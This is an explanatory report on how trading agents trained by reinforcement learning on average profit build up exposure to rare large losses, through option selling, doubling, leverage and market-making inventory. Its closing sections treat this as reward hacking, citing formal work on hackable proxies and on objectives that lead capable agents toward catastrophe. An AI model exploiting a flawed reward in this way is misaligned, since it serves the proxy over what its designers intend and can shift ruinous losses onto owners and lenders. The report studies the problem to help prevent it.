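# How Trading Policies Learned from Average Profit Build Up Exposure to Rare Large Losses

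## Trading as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, improves at a task by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behavior to raise later scores. Researchers and some financial firms apply the method to trading, where the obvious score is profit. But some positions make a little money almost all the time and lose a great deal on rare occasions. Until a large loss occurs, they score as well as safer positions, or better. An agent that learns from average profit can therefore end up holding many of them.

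### The training loop

One example is an agent that trades a single stock. At each day's close it observes a *state* consisting of the last 20 closing prices, the number of shares it holds and its cash. It then chooses an *action*: buy, sell or hold. In other designs the agent sets a target position, such as 60% of its capital in the stock. A day later, after the price has moved, the training procedure computes the *reward*, usually the change in the portfolio's value.

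Suppose the agent has 500 dollars in cash and 10 shares priced at 100 dollars each, for a total of 1,500 dollars. It spends the cash on 5 more shares. If the price rises to 102 dollars that day, the portfolio is worth 1,530 dollars and the reward, before subtracting trading costs, is 30. If the price falls to 98, the reward is −30. After 250 such days, about a year of trading, the *episode* ends and another begins, on a different stretch of past prices or in a market simulator.

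The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and it is what training changes. In most recent work it is a neural network, whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a guide for investment managers, define the best policy as the one with the highest expected total reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,R(S_t,A_t,S_{t+1})\right]$$

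Here π is the policy, *S* and *A* are the state and action at each step *t*, *R* is the reward, and *T* is the last step. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows π. If γ is 1 and the reward is the daily change in portfolio value, the rewards add up to the final value minus the starting value, so *J* is the average profit per episode.

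How does training raise *J*? One family of methods works on the policy directly. The procedure runs a batch of episodes with some randomness in the actions, adds up the rewards that followed each action, and shifts the network's numbers so that actions with high totals become more probable. Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, a review of 167 articles, define the direction of the shift as an expected value, which the procedure can estimate from a batch of *N* episodes as

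$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T}G_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_{i,t}\mid S_{i,t})$$

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers and *G* for the total reward from step *t* onward in episode *i*. The factor after *G* is the change in θ that most quickly makes the chosen action more probable, so actions with high totals get the largest push. Methods of another family, such as Q-learning, estimate the total reward to expect from each action in each state, and the policy then picks the action with the highest estimate. Both families learn from rewards that the agent received. A loss that a position could have suffered in some episode, but did not, never enters the sum.

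Because *J* is an average, two policies with the same mean profit rank equally, even if their outcomes spread differently around that mean. Halperin and colleagues call this risk-neutral reinforcement learning and consider it often inadequate for finance, especially when the reward is raw profit and loss. Designers can instead use a reward like the general form given by Hoque and colleagues, which takes a term for return, subtracts weighted terms for risk and trading cost, and adds one for compliance with rules. Another common choice is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, although it too can miss rare large losses.

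### Tails and exposure

In finance, a return is the percentage gain or loss on an investment over some period. In reinforcement learning, the word also means the total reward of an episode. A *return distribution* gives the probability of every possible return. Its *tails* are the two ends, which contain the rare, very large gains and losses. This report focuses on the loss tail.

A distribution has a *fat tail* if extreme outcomes are more probable than they would be under a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, a daily fall of five standard deviations or more would happen about once in 3.5 million trading days, or roughly 14,000 years. Stock markets have fallen that far in a day several times in living memory. *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists normally distributed shocks among the textbook assumptions that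 fail on a live trading desk, along with costless execution and almost continuous trading.

*Exposure* is what a position would lose if a given event happened. It exists from the moment the agent takes the position, whether or not the event ever happens. A record of past profits includes only the losses that occurred, so a portfolio can have a very large exposure even if it has never lost money.

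### Selling a put option

The standard example of such a portfolio uses a put option, which gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price (the strike) on a set date. The seller of the put receives an upfront payment (the premium) and must buy the share at the strike if the buyer exercises that right.

Say a stock trades at 100 dollars. An agent sells a one-month put with a strike of 90 dollars and collects a premium of 1 dollar. If the stock ends the month at 90 dollars or higher, the buyer has no reason to use the option and the agent keeps the dollar. If it ends lower, the agent has to buy the stock for 90 dollars, which is more than it is worth.

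| Stock price after one month | Seller pays out | Seller's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0 | +1 |
| 90 | 0 | +1 |
| 85 | 5 | −4 |
| 80 | 10 | −9 |
| 50 | 40 | −39 |
| 0 | 90 | −89 |

The seller can make at most 1 dollar on this trade. The exposure to a fall to 50 dollars is 39 dollars, or 39 months of premium. Selling ten puts brings in 10 dollars a month and creates an exposure of 390 dollars.

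Suppose the stock has a 98.5% chance of ending at 90 or above, a 1% chance of ending at 80, and a 0.5% chance of ending at 50. The seller's average profit is then 0.985 × 1 − 0.01 × 9 − 0.005 × 39 = 0.70 dollars a month, so selling the put is better than doing nothing by the risk-neutral standard.

### Two measures of tail risk

Risk managers have ways to describe the part of this trade that the average hides. Write *L* for the loss over the period, with losses as positive numbers, so that a profit of 1 dollar is a loss of −1. *Value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α:

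$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(L)=\min\{\ell : P(L\le \ell)\ge \alpha\}$$

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{1}\mathrm{VaR}_{u}(L)\,du$$

For the put seller, the 95% VaR is −1 dollar, a small profit. It does not reflect the risk of a loss, because the seller makes money in 98.5% of months. The 99% VaR is 9 dollars, since the loss is 9 dollars or less with probability 99.5%. The worst 1% of outcomes is split equally between the 39-dollar loss and the 9-dollar loss, so the 99% CVaR is 24 dollars.

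Suppose next that the crash is worse and the stock falls to 20 dollars, for a loss of 69. The 99% VaR is still 9, because VaR does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. The 99% CVaR rises to 39. But CVaR still averages the crash with milder losses, which is one reason to look separately at severity, the damage that a single failure does.

### Where learned trading policies are in use

The training loop stays the same across financial tasks, while the actions and rewards change. Halperin and colleagues describe the main designs as follows.

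| Task | What the policy decides | Typical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Order execution | How much of a large order to trade in the next interval | Price obtained, minus penalties for moving the market and for the risk of the unfinished part |
| Portfolio allocation | The share of capital in each asset | Risk-adjusted return after costs |
| Option hedging | How much of the underlying asset to hold against an option | The negative of a risk-adjusted hedging cost |
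| Market making | The prices at which to offer to buy and to sell | The spread earned, minus penalties for inventory and for trades against better-informed parties |
| Algorithmic trading | Whether to buy, sell or hold | Profit, often with a penalty for variance or large drawdowns |

The best evidence that reinforcement learning is used in real trading comes from order execution. *About Aiden*, a page from the Royal Bank of Canada's AI laboratory, RBC Borealis, describes a platform that uses reinforcement learning with neural networks to carry out clients' orders. The platform's first algorithm targets the volume-weighted average price, a common execution benchmark, and the bank announced a second algorithm in 2022. The trade-press report *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* also describes Aiden as in live use for equities.

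Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, counts deployments much more strictly. He accepts one as confirmed only if there is documentation of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards surrounded it and how its effect was measured. He lists finance among the fields with no confirmed cases because it "appears only as a historical backtest", a test on past market data. This does not flatly contradict RBC's account, since RBC is describing its own product and Rawat leaves most of the finance literature to other surveys. It seems fair to conclude that learned execution policies do trade real orders, and that outsiders have little means of checking how well. An execution policy works within an order that a client has already placed, so it has far less room to build up exposure than a policy that chooses its own positions.

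J.P. Morgan's record is more mixed. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017) reports that the bank planned a global rollout of LOXM, an execution system built on deep reinforcement learning. FX Markets' *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank later phased out a neural-network model for currency orders, launched in 2019, citing complexity and problems with interpreting data. *JP Morgan testing deep hedging of exotics* describes trials of deep hedging on the bank's own books from October 2021, which executives expected to lead to full use within months. This is evidence that the bank seriously tested the method and intended to extend its use, but not that it did so.

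Most of what researchers published in 2025 and 2026 stops short of live trading:

- **Hedging.** François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) trained a network to hedge portfolios of S&P 500 index options and tested it on historical data from 2020 to 2023, where it beat traditional hedging rules. Their method takes account of the variance risk premium, the extra return that option sellers tend to earn for bearing the risk of large price swings.
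- **Volatility trading.** Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *OPHR*, trained one agent to bet on larger or smaller price swings through cryptocurrency options, and a second to choose how to hedge those bets. They report higher profits and better risk-adjusted results than their baselines on data from 2021 to 2024. A bet on smaller swings typically means selling options, so this agent's choices include positions much like the put seller's.
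- **Execution.** Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes an agent that tries to maximize profit while it moves toward a target position, in a simulator built from historical data. The learned policies made more money than a hand-written rule, but they did not always reach the target.
- **Currency trading.** The evaluation in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) is simulation-only and leaves out production risk controls such as kill switches.
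- **Portfolio allocation.** The developers of *FinRL-X* (2026), an open-source trading system, went as far as paper trading, in which orders pass through a broker's system without real money.

Agents built on language models are a separate case. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes private investors who let Claude and Codex agents trade for them in 2026. In the article, the US chief executive of the trading platform Moomoo estimates that agents could execute about 20% of the platform's trading volume by the end of the year. These investors set up their agents with written prompts, which is different from adjusting a policy's parameters to raise trading profit, so evidence about one kind of agent does not automatically apply to the other. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that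 professional traders are less impressed and expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for some time.

Industry surveys do not show how common profit-trained policies are. In a March 2025 report by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, 63.3% of the 30 regulators and self-regulatory organizations that responded saw algorithmic trading as a current or near-term use of AI in their markets. Only 7.6% of 184 industry respondents reported using AI for algorithmic trading, high-frequency trading or market making. Both figures cover all types of AI, not just policies trained on profit.

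A policy that profits by taking on the risk of rare large losses can collect steadily rising rewards throughout training. Each position it adds increases the amount it would lose in a crash, but the reward does not include that loss until a crash happens.

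## How training on average profit builds up exposure

A trade that gains 1 dollar on 999 days in 1,000 and loses 500 dollars on the remaining day earns an average of 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 500 = 0.499 dollars a day. An agent that maximizes average profit should take this trade, even if its account holds only 400 dollars and one bad day would wipe it out.

Suppose next that the bad day costs 1,500 dollars. The average is now 0.999 − 1.5 = −0.501 dollars a day, so the agent should avoid the trade. But any stretch of days without the bad one still shows a profit of 1 dollar every day.

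An agent can hold such a trade for any of three reasons. The reward may include the loss at its true probability but give no special weight to ruin. The training data may not contain a bad day. Or the reward formula may remove most of the loss even when a bad day occurs. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about the others.

### What a policy-gradient update does

A simple policy might have one adjustable number, θ. Each morning it opens the trade with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and otherwise it does nothing and receives a reward of 0. The probability *p* starts at 0.5.

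Under the policy-gradient rule, each day contributes its reward times the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action changes with θ. For opening the trade, that rate is 1 − *p*, or 0.5. A good day with the trade open therefore contributes +0.5. A bad day contributes −250 if the loss is 500, and −750 if it is 1,500. A day without the trade contributes nothing. The average over many days is

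$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update}]=p\,(1-p)\,m$$

where *m* is the average reward on a day with the trade open. If the result is positive, training makes the trade more probable.

| What the reward contains | *m* | Average update at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 500 at its true frequency | +0.499 | +0.125 |
| Loss of 1,500 at its true frequency | −0.501 | −0.125 |
| No bad day in the data, whatever the loss | +1 | +0.250 |
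| Loss of 1,500, clipped to 10 | +0.989 | +0.247 |
| Loss of 1,500, capped at the account's 400 | +0.599 | +0.150 |

Only one row has a negative update. In the last three rows, the agent learns to take the trade even if the true loss is 1,500 dollars and the trade loses money on average.

### Indifference to ruin

In the first row, training works as intended. The reward includes the whole loss, and the agent correctly learns that the trade is profitable on average. But the average doesn't reflect that an account can run out of money before it earns that profit.

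Suppose the agent scales its position with its account, so that it gains 0.25% on a good day and loses 125% on a bad one, the same proportions as gaining 1 dollar or losing 500 in a 400-dollar account. After 5,000 trading days, or about 20 years, 99.3% of such accounts have gone bankrupt. The average final balance is still about 590,000 dollars after subtracting the debts of the bankrupt accounts. All of it comes from the 0.7% of accounts that never had a bad day, which hold more than 100 million dollars each. Because of this high average, the strategy scores very well under a risk-neutral objective.

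A different objective would change that rating, but more data would not, because the agent already has the right probabilities. For example, an agent that maximizes the average logarithm of its account balance would hold only about 0.4 units of the trade in a $400 account, and a bad day would cost it half the account.

### A loss that is absent from the training data

If the data contain no bad day, the update is +0.25 whether the missing loss is $500, $1,500 or $1 million. A sensible objective may not fix this, since even a penalty for large losses stays at zero if no large loss occurs. The data can easily miss an event that happens once in 1,000 days.

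*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much training data can matter. The researchers trained agents to hedge a portfolio of S&P 500 options, choosing actions to improve CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, rather than average profit. One version trained on the index's actual history from 1996 to 2017, which includes the 2008 crisis. Another trained in a simulator with constant volatility and no crashes. Both versions used the same learning algorithm and trading costs, and both were tested on data from 2018 to 2023.

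The agent trained on history learned to favor positions that gain when the index falls. Its average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes was 3.1% smaller than under delta hedging, the standard rule for offsetting small price moves. The agent trained in the crash-free simulator did not learn this preference and did not beat delta hedging, so an objective that weights tail losses did not make up for the lack of crashes in the training data. In exchange for its protection against large losses, the historically trained agent did 7% to 10% worse than delta hedging in rising markets. The evidence comes from a single test period.

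### Reward formulas that remove the loss

Training can also understate losses that the agent has experienced. Developers often *clip* rewards, replacing any value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself, because one extreme value can destabilize the training of a neural network. If the limit is 10, a loss of 1,500 is counted as a loss of 10. This changes the trade's average reward from −0.501 to +0.989, so the agent can learn to take the trade even after experiencing the large loss hundreds of times.

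Another such formula credits profit only when the agent closes a position. The agent can then put off a loss by keeping the losing position open. This only delays the loss if the position is closed or valued by the end of the episode. Otherwise, the reward never includes the loss. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that avoids this delay by revaluing the agent's holdings at every step. A reward based only on cash flows would give the same total if the final holdings were valued, because the step-by-step changes in value add up to the final one. But price changes on held stock would reach the agent only at the end, which would make it hard to learn which action was responsible.

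Bankruptcy rules can have a similar effect. Suppose an episode ends when the account reaches zero and the reward is the change in the account's value. If an agent with 400 dollars loses 1,500, its reward is −400, and a broker or lender outside the simulation bears the other 1,100 dollars. The trade's average reward becomes 0.999 − 0.4 = +0.599. After bankruptcy the agent also loses its later rewards, but the average stays positive even when these are counted. In a 250-day episode, the account and the forgone rewards total at most 649 dollars, while the loss would have to count as 999 dollars for the agent to break even.

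### Why the position keeps growing

Most trading policies choose how much to hold as well as whether to trade. Let *k* be the number of units. With a loss of 500 at its true frequency, the average reward is

$$J(k)=0.499\,k$$

Average profit rises by 0.499 for each unit added to the position size *k*, so the tenth unit adds as much as the first. Training keeps pushing *k* upward because nothing in the objective limits it. If the bad day is missing from the data, each unit adds 1 and the push is about twice as strong.

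Clipping makes exposure grow up to a point. If the formula clips both gains and losses at 10 dollars, the average reward rises until *k* reaches 10, when the daily gain hits the limit. By then the agent's exposure is 5,000 dollars in the milder version of the trade and 15,000 in the worse one, but a bad day still counts as a loss of only 10 dollars in the reward.

With a capped bankruptcy penalty, what the agent learns can depend on the position sizes it tries. Suppose the true loss is 1,500 per unit and the account holds 400. A position of up to 0.27 units cannot bankrupt the agent, and within this range a larger position lowers the average reward. Above it, the penalty stays at 400, so each further unit adds 0.999 to the average reward, which turns positive at about 0.4 units. An agent that starts with tiny positions may therefore learn to avoid the trade, while one that tries large positions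 learns to hold as much as it can.

In practice, something outside this arithmetic stops the growth, such as a maximum position set by the designer, a broker's demand for more collateral, or orders large enough to move the price against the agent. A bad day during training can also shrink the position, but it will start growing again if the average reward is still positive.

Exposure can grow even after training has finished. Wang, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios*, trained policies to decide when to close *short straddles* on the S&P 500 index. In a short straddle, the trader sells a call option, which gives its buyer the right to buy at a set price (the strike), and a put option with the same strike. In the main test, the number of contracts in each new position depended on the current value of the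 part of the portfolio that held it, so profits in calm markets led to larger positions, even though the policy itself never changed.

### Trades that produce this payoff

**Selling options.** The put seller of the previous section collects small premiums and pays out a large sum in a crash. A straddle seller collects two premiums and can lose on a large move in either direction. With call premium *C*, put premium *P*, strike *K* and final index level *S*, the profit before costs is

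$$C+P-|S-K|$$

The gain cannot exceed the two premiums, while the loss grows with the size of the move. Straddles also lose on moderate moves, so their losses are much more frequent than one in 1,000. In Wang and colleagues' test on data from January 2024 to June 2026, about 57% of the trades under their best learned policy made money. This policy was a network that first learned from the best exits in past data and was then adjusted by reinforcement learning. It returned 37.5% on average over the period, against 11.6% for holding every straddle to expiry, and its largest fall from a peak was about 4%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning alone returned 0.2%.

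The test period had short bursts of volatility but nothing like 2008 or March 2020, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating the policy's largest fall, 4.0%, as an upper bound on its risk. When they retrained the policy without the term that penalizes tail risk, its average return rose from 35.6% to 36.8% and its largest fall grew to 4.2%. These differences are too small to show that removing the penalty helps, but a developer with only these results would have little reason to keep it.

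**Doubling.** An agent can produce the same payoff by adding to losing positions. Suppose it bets 1 dollar on a fair coin, doubles the bet after every loss, and stops after the first win. A win on any round recovers all earlier losses and leaves a profit of 1 dollar. If the agent can afford ten rounds, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all of them, for a total loss of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 dollars. Otherwise, it makes 1 dollar.

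In a market, the agent would buy more of an asset as its price falls, so that a small rebound makes the whole position profitable. Its exposure is then largest when the trade is going badly. The coin game has an average profit of zero, so an agent that receives the full loss at its true frequency gains nothing on average by playing, and with trading costs it would lose money. Doubling becomes attractive if the long losing streak is missing from the data, or if the reward counts profit only when a position closes and ignores the value of open positions. This conclusion follows from the arithmetic, not from experiments on learned policies.

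**Leverage.** Borrowing can turn an ordinary investment into one with a small chance of ruin. A trader with 100 dollars who borrows 900 can hold 1,000 dollars of shares. A 10% fall then wipes out the trader's money, and a 30% fall leaves the trader 200 dollars in debt. If the shares earn slightly more on average than the interest on the loan, average profit rises in proportion to the amount borrowed. A risk-neutral agent will therefore borrow as much as its lender or a leverage cap allows.

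### Inventory in market making

A market maker continually offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and it earns the difference, called the spread. When people sell more to it than they buy from it, it accumulates stock, called its *inventory*. Inventory is negative when the market maker has sold stock that it must buy back later. Either way, it is exposed to price changes.

The best-known experiment on how the reward affects inventory is by Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*. They rebuilt the order books of ten stocks from data for January to August 2010 and let agents place orders in them. Each agent trained on about 120 days of data and faced a test on 40 later days. It could hold at most 10,000 shares in either direction. The plain profit reward was

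$$r=\psi+I\,\Delta m$$

where ψ is what the agent earned from its trades relative to the mid-price (the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices), *I* is its inventory, and Δ*m* is the change in the mid-price. The second term is the gain or loss on stock that the agent already holds. The alternative, *asymmetrically dampened* profit, cuts gains on inventory by a fraction η but leaves losses intact:

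$$r=\psi+I\,\Delta m-\max(0,\ \eta\, I\,\Delta m)$$

Suppose an agent holds 5,000 shares and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 2 cents. The inventory gains or loses $100, which averages to zero, so a reward based on plain profit gives the agent no incentive to sell. If prices drifted upward during training, that reward gives it an incentive to hold more. With η = 0.6, the gain counts as $40 and the loss as the full $100, for an average of −$30. Dampening therefore penalizes inventory, and the penalty grows with the size of the position and of typical price moves.

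In another test, cutting gains and losses by the same fraction made the agent's problems worse. That fits the arithmetic, because the average stays at zero and the agent still has no reason to shrink its inventory.

Spooner and colleagues measured daily profit in units of 10,000 average spreads. On HSBC shares, the agent trained on plain profit averaged −12.45 with a standard deviation of 155.31, while the one trained with asymmetric dampening at η = 0.6 averaged 13.88 with a standard deviation of 10.60. In a separate comparison on the same stock, the agent moved from large, one-sided inventories to small, balanced ones once η reached about 0.1.

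Dampening reduced the standard deviation for all ten stocks but raised average profit for only five. For Santander, average profit fell from 39.59 to 5.79 as the standard deviation fell from 255.68 to 13.24. So, at least in that sample, large inventories were not always a mistake when judged by average profit. The experiment is good evidence that a plain profit reward can lead to large exposures. It does not show what those exposures would have cost in a crash, because Spooner and colleagues measured position sizes and day-to-day variation but did not test the agents on extreme price moves.

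Later researchers kept the idea and varied the formula. *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making* (2020) includes a version that removes gains on inventory entirely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2022) penalizes inventory directly, subtracting an amount proportional to its size and the time the agent holds it. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) combines dampened profit, a separate reward for trading at good prices, and an inventory penalty. But in the experiments of *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019), agents with a very large inventory penalty set their spreads so wide that they stopped trading.

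The doctoral thesis *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested several rewards in 150 simulated two-hour trading sessions. One reward, labeled "PnL", credited the agent with the spread it earned, subtracted the cost of reducing inventory, and ignored gains and losses from price changes on the inventory it held. The plain profit reward used by Spooner and colleagues includes those gains and losses.

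The agent with this reward held 16,569 shares on average and lost money. The average was 2,975 shares under asymmetric dampening, and between −183 and 199 under the thesis's own inventory penalty, which was tested at four strengths. The agent with the lightest of these four penalties also made the highest profit in the comparison, so controlling exposure does not always reduce profit, although stronger penalties did.

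There is less research outside market making. *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that surprisingly few researchers have built risk-averse trading policies, although some have named them as future work.

### Payment for bearing tail risk

Building up this exposure need not be a failure, because the policy may have correctly learned that taking on tail risk is profitable on average. People pay to get rid of tail risk, and whoever takes it on can earn a premium, as insurance companies do. Sellers of index options tend to earn the variance risk premium, because option prices usually imply more volatility than follows. In the milder version of the one-in-1,000 trade, the agent receives about 1 dollar a day for taking on an average loss of 50 cents.

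This objection is correct but incomplete. Exposure alone does not show that training went wrong, and a policy that avoided all tail risk would give up a legitimate source of income. An investor with 50,000 dollars of capital would lose 1% of it on the same trade's bad day, a risk many would accept.

But the argument depends on conditions that training on average profit does not check:

- **The price has to be right.** If the bad day comes once in 500 days instead of once in 1,000, the premium no longer covers the loss. An agent whose data contain no bad day cannot tell these cases apart, and it cannot tell a loss of 500 from a loss of 1,500. Wang and colleagues' straddle returns have the same ambiguity. Without a crisis in the test period, it is unclear how much of the 37.5% was a lasting premium and how much was luck.
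- **The owner has to want the risk.** A firm that sets up a market maker to earn spreads has not thereby decided to bet on the direction of the price. If the agent builds up a large inventory, the firm is running a different business from the one it planned, even if the bet is a good one.
- **The capital has to cover the loss.** A fair premium is of little use to an account of 400 dollars that can lose 500. Its owner is ruined on the bad day and cannot stay in the trade to earn the average, and any loss beyond the account falls on someone else who may never have agreed to bear it.

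The exposure becomes a failure when the agent has mispriced the loss, the owner did not intend to take the risk, or the loss exceeds the capital.

### The reward as an imperfect proxy

This is a financial case of a more general problem. In *reward hacking*, an agent does well by the reward it trains on, the *proxy*, and badly by what its designers actually want, the *true reward*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ that the two rank in opposite orders:

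$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Suppose the proxy is the reward in a sample without bad days, and the true reward is average profit with the loss included. If the loss is 1,500 dollars, the proxy ranks trading above doing nothing but the true reward ranks it below, so the two are hackable. If the loss is 500 dollars and the only choice is how often to trade, both rank more trading above less, so they don't conflict. Adding a safer option can create a conflict. If a safe trade earns 0.70 dollars every day, the proxy still ranks the risky trade first because it earns 1 dollar a day in the sample, although its true average is only 0.499 dollars.

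Skalse and colleagues prove that such conflicts are very hard to rule out. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. Small changes to a policy can shift these frequencies in many directions, and for two different reward functions, some shift will usually raise the value under one and lower it under the other. Over all policies that can randomize their actions, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one gives all policies the same value. For a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist.

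Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms. A designer can sometimes leave a room out of the reward without causing harm, as long as the omitted parts together matter less than any single part that remains. A trading reward that omits the 1,500-dollar loss breaks this rule, because the omitted loss averages 1.50 dollars a day, while the remaining part averages about 1 dollar.

Skalse and colleagues add that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A bad policy could score well on a hackable reward, but training may not find that policy. Later work uses a definition closer to what a trading firm would see. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under some base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, hacking then occurs when the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true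 reward than the base policy. Daily profit could be such a proxy. It may be a fair measure of how well a desk with small, varied positions is doing, but it becomes a much worse one when an agent searches for whatever position raises it most.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the stronger claim that a fixed *consequentialist* objective tends to lead to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. An objective is consequentialist, in their sense, if it evaluates outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them, as profit does. They argue that the danger comes from competence, because only a skilled agent can find the extreme outcomes that a flawed objective rates highly.

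Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much the proxy *r̂* has to reveal about the true reward *r\** if the agent's average performance is to stay above a safety threshold *V*†:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the information the proxy contains about the true reward. On the right, *p*<sub>att</sub>(*o*) is the probability that a capable agent could bring about outcome *o* if it tried, averaged over possible environments. *V̄* and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of true performance when an agent maximizes a reward chosen without knowledge of what the designer wants. The *d*<sub>KL</sub> term measures how far the safety threshold is above that level. The bound is large when arbitrary goals lead to terrible results and each outcome is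 hard to attain, because the designer then has to identify many safe alternatives.

Part of this carries over to trading. In the 1,500-dollar example, better optimization makes the outcome worse. An untrained policy that opens the trade half the time loses about 0.25 dollars a day on average. A policy trained well on data without bad days opens the trade every day, loses twice as much, and then increases its position size.

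The theorem fits trading less well in other respects. Random behavior is safe under its conditions, but a random trader with access to borrowed money can easily go bankrupt. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, although Marklund and colleagues prove a version that relaxes this somewhat. In trading, designers can often name and estimate what the objective omits, such as the loss in a crash. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix a flaw once they find it, but see the difficulty in the number of flaws that remain. For instance, a firm that penalizes option selling may still get an agent that doubles its losing positions.

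## Risk-adjusted rewards that still miss the largest losses

Developers who want a trading agent to care about risk often replace profit with a risk-adjusted score. The best known is the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe introduced in 1966 to compare mutual fund managers. For a return *R* and a risk-free rate *r<sub>f</sub>*, it is

$$S=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]-r_f}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[R]}}$$

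Over *n* independent days, the average total profit grows in proportion to *n* and its standard deviation in proportion to √*n*. Analysts therefore turn a daily ratio of the two into an annual one by multiplying it by about 15.8, the square root of the number of trading days in a year.

The milder one-in-1,000 trade, which gains 1 dollar on most days and loses 500 on a bad one, has an average profit of 0.499 dollars a day and a standard deviation of 15.8 dollars. Ignoring interest, its annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.50. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) gives 0.45 for the S&P 500 from 1926 to 2000. So the trade looks slightly better than the stock market by this measure, even with the loss included at its true frequency.

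The Sharpe ratio uses only the mean and the standard deviation, and very different trades can share both. A coin flip that wins 16.33 dollars or loses 15.34 has the same mean and standard deviation, and so the same Sharpe ratio, as the one-in-1,000 trade, whose worst day costs 500 dollars.

Position size does not change the Sharpe ratio. Ten units of the trade have ten times the average profit and standard deviation of one unit, so the ratio stays at 0.50 while the exposure rises from 500 to 5,000 dollars. Unlike a profit reward, a Sharpe reward does not favor larger positions, so something else has to determine the size.

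All of this assumes the data contain the bad day. In a sample without one, the profit is 1 dollar every day, the standard deviation is zero and the ratio has no upper bound. Real profits fluctuate a little. If they average 1 dollar on ordinary days with a standard deviation of 1 dollar, the annual ratio in a sample without a bad day is 15.8, about 30 times the true value.

Value at risk (VaR) misses the loss, as it did for the put seller at the 95% level. The trade's 99% VaR is −1 dollar, while its 99% CVaR is 49.10 dollars. Because the VaR is negative, a reward that subtracts a multiple of it rises with each extra unit of the trade, through both the average profit and the risk term.

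### The differential Sharpe ratio

A Sharpe ratio describes a whole series of returns, but many training procedures work best with a reward after every step. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, Moody and Saffell trained trading systems on profit, on the Sharpe ratio and on a step-by-step version called the *differential Sharpe ratio*, which measures how much the latest return changes a running estimate of the Sharpe ratio.

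In its usual form, the procedure keeps a moving average *A* of returns and a moving average *B* of squared returns:

$$A_t=A_{t-1}+\eta\,(R_t-A_{t-1}),\qquad B_t=B_{t-1}+\eta\,(R_t^2-B_{t-1})$$

The small number η sets how quickly old returns fade. The variance is *B* − *A*², so without the risk-free rate the running Sharpe ratio is *A*/√(*B* − *A*²). Differentiating this with respect to η, at η = 0, gives the reward for step *t*:

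$$D_t=\frac{B_{t-1}\,(R_t-A_{t-1})-\tfrac12 A_{t-1}\,(R_t^2-B_{t-1})}{(B_{t-1}-A_{t-1}^2)^{3/2}}$$

The calm sample has an average profit of 1 dollar and a standard deviation of 1, so *A* = 1 and *B* = 2.

| Profit that day | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1 |
| −500 | −126,001 |

If the bad day comes, its penalty outweighs everything else the agent has learned, but clipping rewards at 10 would remove nearly all of that penalty.

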